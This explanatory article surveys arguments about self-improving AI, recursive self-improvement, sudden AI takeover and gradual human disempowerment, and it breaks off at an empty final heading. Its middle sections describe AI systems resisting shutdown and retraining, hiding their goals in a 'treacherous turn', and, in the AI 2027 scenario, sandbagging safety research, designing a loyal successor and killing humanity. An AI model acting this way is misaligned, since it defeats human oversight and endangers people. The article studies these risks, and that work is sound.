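# Self-improving superintelligence and independence from human control: the arguments and the myths

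## What is being claimed: superintelligence, self-improvement and independence

Some researchers and AI companies expect that artificial intelligence will one day take over the work of improving itself. If each system could build a better one, they argue, AI might quickly and far surpass people, and might then no longer need or obey them. Others think that the process would stall, or that people would stay in charge throughout. The idea that machines will take control is older than the computer industry. Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

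People often treat at least three predictions as one: that AI could become far more capable than any human, that it could get there by improving itself, and that it would end up independent of us. Any one of them could be true and the others false.

### Superintelligence and Good's argument

The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many ordinary tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He left open what a superintelligence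 would be made of and whether it would be conscious, so a system without consciousness could meet the definition. The present debate is about AI systems that greatly outperform the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

The argument that ties superintelligence to self-improvement comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

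Quotations of the passage often stop there. The longer extract in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* continues with the line that made the passage famous, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. It also includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", though he offered no argument that it would be.

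Good's argument is very short, and it relies on two assumptions he did not defend. A machine that is better than every human at designing machines can design better machines than any human can. Good also assumes that it can design a machine better than itself and that this step can keep being repeated, but neither follows. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text, where one AI would create a second, which would create a third, each better at AI research than the last. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, makes the repetition explicit by describing each generation of machines as creating more intelligent machines in turn.

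Good also did not say how long each improvement would take. His premises would hold even if each machine took twenty years to produce a better one, but hardly anyone would call that an explosion. The term "intelligence explosion" therefore now means a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI, so that years of advances take months or less.

Another difference is that Good started with a machine that already exceeds everyone at everything. People now debate whether the self-improvement loop could begin with much less capable systems, which do some parts of AI research very well and other parts badly.

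### How developers build a model, and how a model could help

Engineers create a modern AI model by writing a comparatively short program that trains a neural network, rather than by writing the model itself line by line. The network is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. The training program compares the prediction with what came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of word fragments, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The resulting network can continue almost any text, and in learning to do so it has absorbed a great deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming.

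The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Automatic tests can score code, while human raters, or another model that imitates their preferences, may score conversational replies. The training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

Finally, the company deploys the model, typically by freezing the weights and running many copies on its servers. Engineers can also connect the model to ordinary software, called a harness, that lets it use tools such as a browser or a terminal. The harness feeds the results back to the model, which then chooses its next step. An AI model that pursues a task over many steps in this way is called an agent.

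Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to write a new skill into them by hand. A much better model usually means another training run, and an AI system helps by doing the jobs around that run. The company behind the Claude models sorts these jobs into two groups in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. An agent that contributed to its own successor might:

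- write the code that trains the network, or make it faster
- generate training data, for instance mathematics problems with answers that a program can check
- run small experiments to find out which changes to the training recipe help
- launch the large training run that produces the successor, and repair it when it fails

Anthropic runs a small-scale version of this with every model it releases. Staff give Claude code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. On another occasion, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag. Claude's own weights did not change in either case, and the benefit goes to the models the company trains next.

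This is very different from a running program that edits its own mind, which is how many people picture self-improvement. That picture appears in an essay on Edge, which describes a "seed AI", an easily modifiable machine intelligence that creates a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Popular accounts also attribute it to Good. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says he proposed a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself, but Good wrote about designing better machines. The same article illustrates self-improvement with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. People designed AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure, and that procedure stayed the same from the first game to the last. A system that gets better under a fixed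 training method is learning, whereas the self-improvement that matters for an intelligence explosion means improving the method, or the model that the method produces.

Two of the possible loops Ord lists come closer to the older picture. An AI could develop ways to fine-tune its own weights, or it could modify its harness. But fine-tuning is more training, and it produces an altered copy that someone or something then has to test and deploy. Modifying the harness leaves the weights unchanged.

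Ord's other examples are loops that work through a cheaper or better pretraining process, better chip designs, and new tools for making chips. These loops move at very different speeds. An agent might rewrite its harness in an afternoon, while a new way of manufacturing chips takes years. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helped to build, and Ord argues that it strongly affects how fast growth could get. A software intelligence explosion is one driven only by better algorithms, data and code, not by more or better chips.

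### The strict and the broad sense of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. People disagree about how much the AI must help for the term to apply.

Anthropic uses the term strictly, for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It says such a system does not exist yet and is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a plainer version from co-founder Jack Clark, that each new Claude could come from the version before it "without human involvement".

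Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) "very inclusively". He applies it to everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and to an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that improves its own files. He also includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out, so RSI in his sense can happen without an intelligence explosion.

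Most news stories raise the question of whether AI has begun to improve itself, and the answer is yes in the broad sense but no in the strict one. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, this meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. The 26% is a measure of how far self-improvement in the broad sense has gone. It does not meet the strict definition because people still supervise the work and contribute to it.

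The experts in that report can seem to contradict each other for the same reason. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls RSI probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Their views are compatible, because Thickstun is describing ordinary practice in AI laboratories and Aguirre is talking about fully autonomous improvement, which he thinks the companies are approaching.

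The companies' statements need the same care. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, while Anthropic says it has not reached RSI yet. This disagreement may not reflect any difference in their technology. Scientific American reports that in October 2025 Clark had already distinguished RSI from existing systems, which he described as AI that "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

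Self-improvement matters even when it falls short of the strict sense. Help from AI could speed up progress considerably while people still choose every research direction, and Anthropic thinks this is the most likely near future. How much AI has sped up progress so far has to be measured and can't be settled by either definition. The claim that "recursive self-improvement has begun" does not imply that people have stopped directing the research.

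Even the strict sense leaves a role for people. When Anthropic imagines models that build their successors, it expects human effort to shift mostly to overseeing, validating and verifying a "virtual lab" of AI systems. People would contribute nothing to the building work, but they could still watch it and, if the oversight arrangements held, stop it.

### Four kinds of independence

"Independent of human control" can mean several different things, and arguments about superintelligence often slide from one to another.

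- Independence in development is the ability to build successors without people. A model that chose the experiments, wrote the code, trained the next model and checked the result by itself would have it. This is strict RSI.
- Independence in operation means acting without approval. A trading program has it in a small way when it buys and sells shares with nobody confirming each order.
- Independence in goals means pursuing ends that nobody gave the system. Suppose that a company asks an agent to tidy a database, and the agent also hides a copy of itself so that nobody can delete it.
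- Independence in material support means running without human labour. Machines would have to generate the electricity, repair the servers and replace worn-out chips, as well as mine and refine what all of this requires.

None of these implies the others. A system could design its successor and still shut down within hours if power station staff stopped work. Anthropic writes that under full RSI the pace of progress would depend largely on the supply of computing power, and it lists chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion among the possible limits. The same system might build successors only because its developers told it to, and might stop when they told it to, in which case it would be independent only in development.

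The other combinations are also possible. The trading program acts without approval, but it has no purposes of its own and will never build another trading program. An agent with aims that its developers never intended would be untrustworthy, but it would not be free to act alone if a person reviewed each of its actions. A fully automated mine, factory and solar farm could keep themselves running for decades while the software controlling them did exactly what its owners asked.

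Butler's letter is an early example of treating two of these separately. He thought that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. But his machines would still need people to feed them, to mend them when they were "sick" and to help bring new machines into the world, and he expected them to treat us kindly for that reason. That expectation is doubtful, since people have often mistreated those whose labour they relied on. But the letter does show that machines could depend on people materially without being under human authority.

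One kind of independence may cause another even when the two are logically separate, and much of the worry about RSI concerns this possibility. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Anthropic says that today's models are misaligned in rare cases, and that these cases could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Ord mentions a more deliberate route, in which a single misaligned AI uses its part in the research to corrupt every later system. Both causal claims need their own evidence, because a system's ability to build its successor does not establish either.

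### Three positions and the questions that divide them

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Some writers expect it to happen suddenly, when accelerating self-improvement puts a misaligned system far ahead and it takes power before anyone can respond. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without anyone seizing power. A third group expects neither, doubting that self-improvement would go far or that people would give up important decisions. Some in this group reject the idea of superhuman AI altogether, including the technology writer Kelly (2017), who calls it a myth in *The AI Cargo Cult*.

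They part on four questions:

1. Does self-improvement compound, with each gain making the next one easier or faster, or does it fade?
2. Has it begun, and if so, how much is it speeding up AI development?
3. Would a more capable system seek independence, or would it go on doing what people ask?
4. Could an AI system exist without human labour?

For a sudden takeover to happen, a system must improve quickly, have goals that conflict with ours, and either manage without human workers or find a way to keep them working. Gradual disempowerment could happen with only moderate progress and with systems that have no goals of their own, so a sceptic who disproved the intelligence explosion would still have to answer the argument for gradual disempowerment.

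## The case that a self-improving AI would take power from humans

Much the same people have argued for two decades that a self-improving AI would take power suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, has warned since the early 2000s that such an AI would be deadly unless its designers got its goals right. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro explained why AI systems with different purposes might all resist shutdown. Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The bluntest version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

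They argue that a system would harm people because people are in its way, or because it has another use for the land, energy and materials that people live on. None of them expects machines to hate people or to avenge mistreatment. When they say that a system has a goal, they mean that it reliably picks actions that bring about some result, whether or not it feels anything.

### Six premises

The writers differ in emphasis, but their argument comes down to six premises:

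1. AI systems reach the level of human experts at AI research.
2. Improvement then feeds on itself, because a better system is also a better researcher.
3. The result is a system far more capable than people, including at the things that win power, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.
4. The system's goals are not reliably the ones its developers intended.
5. Goals of that sort give the system reason to resist correction and to gain resources.
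6. The system gets far enough ahead of everyone who might stop it to succeed.

Improvement can't compound until AI does a large share of the research, so premise 2 depends on premise 1. Premise 3 usually depends on both, though people could also build a vastly superhuman system slowly and mostly on their own. Premise 4 is independent of the other three because it concerns how training shapes goals, and it could be true of a system that never improved itself.

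Premise 5 is a general claim about what a system has reason to do, given its goals. It could be true even if every AI had exactly the goals its makers wanted, but the behavior it describes is dangerous only if premise 4 is also true. Premise 6 depends most on the other premises, because an AI would need superhuman ability to get ahead of people and would probably need to improve quickly to get ahead of rival AI projects.

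Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to speed up its own development, but their conclusion requires only that somebody builds a superintelligence by some route. Refuting the intelligence explosion would therefore remove the main reason to expect a *sudden* takeover, but it would not weaken the worry about the AI's goals.

### From expert researcher to superintelligence

Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance", as *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book, explains. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. People supply nearly all the effort at first. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so a gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind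 the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant and the effort grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential.

Sceptics reply that improving AI would get harder too quickly for this to happen. But the idea that AI will take over AI research now has support well beyond the group that first proposed it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) argue that AI is on track to automate most of this research within a few years. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

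Bostrom argues that self-improvement would take an AI far above human level, not just up to it, because software has advantages no brain has. Engineers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. He also borrows a comparison from Yudkowsky. On a scale that includes superintelligence, a village idiot and Einstein might stand almost side by side, though the distance between them seems enormous to us. If so, nothing would make progress stop in the narrow human range.

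The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted this in 2015. In a remark that Brundage quotes, he suggested that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. Bengio has since co-written a paper with Chan and colleagues in which they consider it possible that AI could rapidly surpass human experts in most fields. His change of mind doesn't settle the matter, and they describe their evidence as preliminary.

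### Why its goals might not be ours

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein that wants to spend its life counting the blades of grass in a yard. This description is odd but consistent, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. The thesis counters the hope that a clever enough machine would discover what is right and then do it. The machine might understand human morality in great detail and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do.

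The thesis shows only that a superintelligence could have bad goals, though people sometimes treat it as showing that one would. Premise 4 needs a further reason to think that developers will fail to give the system the goals they intend, and proponents of the argument have offered two.

In 2014 the usual worry was that a superintelligence would follow instructions too literally, like a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. This worry looks weaker now that language models usually interpret loosely worded requests correctly.

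Yudkowsky and Soares start from a different problem, that developers don't write goals into a modern AI system. Engineers adjust the weights until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there. The main analogy is evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to eat energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. That worked until people invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. Nobody who had watched early humans eat fruit would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, a system that helped people throughout training might be pursuing something that coincides with helping people only under training conditions.

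The analogy with evolution is limited because developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and train it again, while evolution had no foresight and could not inspect what it was producing. The main question is whether developers can do this well enough before the system is powerful. The book's title is also broader than its argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible, and they want governments to ban the work until people know how to do it safely.

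### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro's paper opens with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argues that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off, not because it fears death, and it would seek more computing power because that would help it win more games. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a sufficiently capable system will have them unless something counteracts them.

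Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the thesis that most final goals give a capable agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. According to Brundage, Bostrom's list consists of preserving itself, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. Keeping its goals is the least obvious of these. If the chess robot's owner plans to retrain it to play draughts, the robot has reason to prevent this, because its current goal is to win at chess and it would win fewer chess games after retraining. Developers therefore can't count on correcting a capable system after they discover that its goals are wrong.

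The list also connects goals to self-improvement. If greater intelligence helps with nearly any goal, a system might improve itself without being asked. But it would have the same problem as its developers, because a more intelligent successor might have different goals, and that would be as bad for the system's current goals as retraining.

The argument covers a system that pursues some outcome in the world, plans far enough ahead to predict that shutdown would prevent that outcome, and has no competing reason to accept shutdown. A system that only ever aimed to finish its current task before a deadline would have much less to gain from seizing power. Critics dispute how far the argument applies to systems that people train rather than design as pure goal-seekers, and researchers have begun to test it experimentally.

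### Why good behaviour might prove little

A misaligned system that understood its situation would have reason to hide its goals for as long as people could still change them. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which the system cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it.

This undermines the obvious safety plan, which is to watch how a system behaves and trust it gradually. A scheming system that recognises a safety test would pass it as often as a trustworthy one, so developers can't tell from a pass which of the two they have. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) describes a model that fabricates research data less and less as its honesty training goes on. The model may have become more honest or better at lying, and its developers can't tell which from its behaviour.

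If behaviour were the only evidence, this theory would be impossible to refute, because good behaviour would count as a disguise and bad behaviour as proof. But developers can also study a model's internal activity, or read the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 leading models will reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. It says that if models still reason mostly in honest English when they begin to automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

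### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. He discusses the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It might have turned this monopoly into lasting control by building up its arsenal and threatening any country that tried to catch up, but it chose not to. Bostrom worries that an AI with a comparable advantage and the wrong goals would use it to take control.

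Fast self-improvement matters here because it can turn a short lead into a large technological advantage. When progress is ordinary, a project two months behind the leader has nearly the same technology. In *AI 2027*, the leading company eventually makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. If that pace held, a two-month lead would equal almost nine years of ordinary research, provided there was that much left to discover.

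The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull away like this. In a passage Brundage quotes, he argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many good parts, so there is no single place to improve it, and that innovation comes from all over the world. The leading American companies have stayed close together so far, which gives his view some support. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project's sequel to its *AI 2027*, accordingly places two rivals only one month behind the leading company.

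But a close race would not necessarily protect people. Rival AI systems might lose less by bargaining with each other than by fighting, and people might have nothing to offer in the negotiation. Humans could also hold a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use obedient AI to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

### AI 2027, stage by stage

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. He and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text as a story. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can do AI research, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

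The story measures progress with a multiplier, which compares how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms with how fast it would without AI's help.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Speeds up coding under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes the best human coder, and runs faster and cheaply | 4 |
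| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, with people giving high-level feedback | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes every human at AI research | 50 |

AI progress speeds up less than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed. But coding is only one part of research, and experiments still take time and chips. Even in June, total AI progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because about half of normal progress comes from more computing power, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

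Automation extends from coding to research once OpenBrain can produce many training exercises for the skills Agent-3 lacks, especially judging which experiments are worth running. By June, most of OpenBrain's staff have nothing useful to add. The best researchers wake each morning to find that another week's worth of progress has been made overnight.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. Only a small part of the training rewards honesty, which the company can check only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 therefore ends up with drives that amount roughly to doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It keeps working because a useless system would arouse suspicion. It plans to design the next system, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4, and it quietly underperforms on any safety research that might expose the plan.

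OpenBrain finds inconclusive evidence of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage, and probes of its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover. But the probes have given false alarms before. An employee leaks the findings to the press in October, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

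In the race ending of *AI 2027*, development continues and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes an indispensable adviser to the American government. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by the end of 2027, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. It persuades the military that China is building terrible new weapons, the Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States, and both countries rapidly build robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both and serves the AIs' interests. By 2030 the robot economy no longer needs people, and the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to clear land it wants for factories and solar panels.

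The order of events matters more than the details. The AI becomes independent first in development, then in goals, and then gradually in operation as officials stop questioning its advice. It attacks only after it no longer depends on humans for material support.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and investigate. The company cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions isolated copies and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without the staff noticing. By watching how its thoughts respond to different training methods, the staff find one that produces a trustworthy successor. People keep control in the sense that the AI is controlled by a committee of ten to twenty executives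 and officials, some of whom fantasise about taking over the world.

The two endings start from the same technology but differ in whether people act on ambiguous evidence and whether they can get a model whose reasoning they can read. The slowdown ending is not meant as a recommendation.

### How the forecast has fared

*AI 2027* never presented 2027 as certain. A note added since publication explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year at the time, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but readers would have had less to check.

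AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did the checking for the first year. Progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the pace in the story, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The average hides a wide spread:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the story had a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
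- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than in the story.
- The length of coding task that models could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the authors' own model. Against the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, the figure was 0.66.
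- AI sped up AI research less than the story said. The graders put the speed-up at the end of 2025 about where they had once put it at the start of that year.

The last result matters most for the takeover argument but is also the least certain. The graders had lowered their estimate for early 2025 after the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools than without. Someone who appears to be one of the graders pointed out on the AI Futures Project blog that the speed-up did grow a good deal during 2025, so the score is arguably too harsh.

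At 65% of the story's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. Newspapers reported the delay as something of a retreat. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. The group's forecasts have since become slightly shorter, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

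The 65% covers only 2025, the part of the story that the authors built by extending existing trends, so it bears on how soon AI might reach expert level at research. Events that year could not test whether a misaligned system would hide its goals or whether it could defeat everyone else. The graders put the leading company zero to two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario, and that difference does bear on premise 6. The authors don't treat the outcome as fixed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

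### Multiplying the probabilities

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* can feel more likely than it is, because each step seems reasonable once the reader has accepted the one before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to correct for this effect in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He split the argument into six steps, gave each a probability assuming all the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied these to estimate the probability that the whole chain would happen by 2070.

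| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
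| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six steps were more likely than not, but his estimate for the conclusion was still only about 5%. Two of his figures were 40%, one for how hard it is to build safe systems and one for whether harmful power-seeking grows out of control. Raising both to 80% and keeping the rest would bring the final estimate to about 21%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

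His argument doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, and the disempowerment it describes could come from many systems acting over a long time. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual can't reject his conclusion for that reason alone.

Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation and calls its typical failure the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people who make this mistake don't imagine the earlier steps having happened. A candidate who has survived five obstacles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be much better than 50%.

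An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three dangerous steps has an 80% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The probability of all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, or about 26%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, 45%, three times gives only 9%, because it ignores that each step is evidence that control is hard. Once the first step happens, the chance of the second rises to 72%, and once both have happened, the chance of the third rises to 79%.

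A chain can also leave out other routes by which an AI could take power. If an AI fails by one route, it or another system may succeed by a different one, so each route adds to the total probability.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid. Carlsmith's figures are already conditional on the earlier steps, so the reply works against him only if he set them too low, and critics have to argue that step by step. The arithmetic is also awkward for anyone nearly certain of doom. A person who is 95% sure of each of six steps, given the ones before, should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion.

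Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this misdescribes their reasoning. They compare the outcome to a chess game against a vastly stronger player, in which anyone can predict the winner without predicting the moves. On their view, the route doesn't matter much, and listing necessary steps makes the result look less likely than it is. The comparison is fair if the AI is that much stronger than us and is working against us, which are premises 3 and 4.

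## The case that humans become subordinate without any takeover

People could also lose authority to AI without a machine seizing it. A company might replace its bookkeepers with software because the software is cheaper. A ministry might let an AI system draft its regulations because officials can't keep up with the volume. Nobody involved wants to put AI in charge, and each decision may make sense for whoever makes it. But after enough such decisions, the institutions people live under might no longer have to respond to them.

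*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this possibility and gives the most developed argument for it. The argument requires only that AI ends up doing most of what people do now, not that there is an intelligence explosion or a scheming AI. "Gradual" describes how this would happen more than how fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that it might take only a few years.

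### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought for almost everything they do, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exercise it. A factory has to offer wages that somebody will accept, and a song spreads only if people care to repeat it. They suggest that we tend to overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever had to do without it.

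Human influence would weaken as AI replaces people in one role after another. If AI replaces workers, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and companies do better by selling to whoever still has money, which may mean governments and other companies. If AI writes most of the news, songs and arguments, ideas that no person thought of can spread widely. AI would also make companies better at harmful things that are already profitable. A games company that profits from compulsive play, for example, would have far better ways to cause it.

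Competition makes it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. Suppose one haulage firm keeps its human dispatchers after its rivals have switched to AI. Its prices are higher, so it loses customers until it switches too or closes. Countries face similar pressure when a rival automates its army or its industry. The old arrangement could disappear even if most people in a trade, or even most governments, preferred to keep it.

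History seems to contradict this. Machines have been replacing human labour for over two centuries, and in that time most people in industrial countries became richer and gained the vote. But earlier machines took over some tasks and left people more valuable at others. Tractors pushed farm workers into factories and offices, where employers needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could do the new jobs as well. That assumes a lot. If much work remains that only people can do, or that customers want a person to do, workers will keep some of their leverage and the older pattern may continue.

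### A treasury that no longer depends on wages

Imagine a democracy that gets $70 of every $100 in tax from wages and wage earners' purchases. Over fifteen years, companies replace most of their staff with AI. Total revenue grows, but only $10 of every $100 now comes from workers, and most of the rest comes from a few companies that run AI systems and data centres. The figures are invented, but this is the kind of consequence Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

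Before the change, the government had a financial reason to look after its citizens. Schools and hospitals partly paid for themselves, because educated and healthy people earned more and so paid more tax. Afterwards, the government may go on funding them because voters demand it or ministers think it right, but it could cut them without losing revenue. A general strike would then worry the finance minister much less than a threat by the largest data centre operator to move abroad.

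Citizens still have their votes, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people inside the state too. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. AI would also take over much police and military work. Rulers have always had to worry that troops ordered to fire on a crowd might refuse, and automated forces could remove that worry.

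The closest real comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens. These states tend to be less democratic and less accountable, as we would expect if governments answer to whoever funds them. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and remains one, so good institutions can survive resource revenue. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and clerks, and a heavily automated state might not.

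Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, would make people rely on the state instead of the economy. People would lose the influence that a job gives them in addition to their vote, and would have to hope that the government stays responsive. It might not, because the companies that supply its revenue could also fund political campaigns, and AI-written media could persuade voters that handing over more decisions is progress. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a world to "cattle in an industrial farm", with almost no say in how they live.

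### Why would owners and voters allow it?

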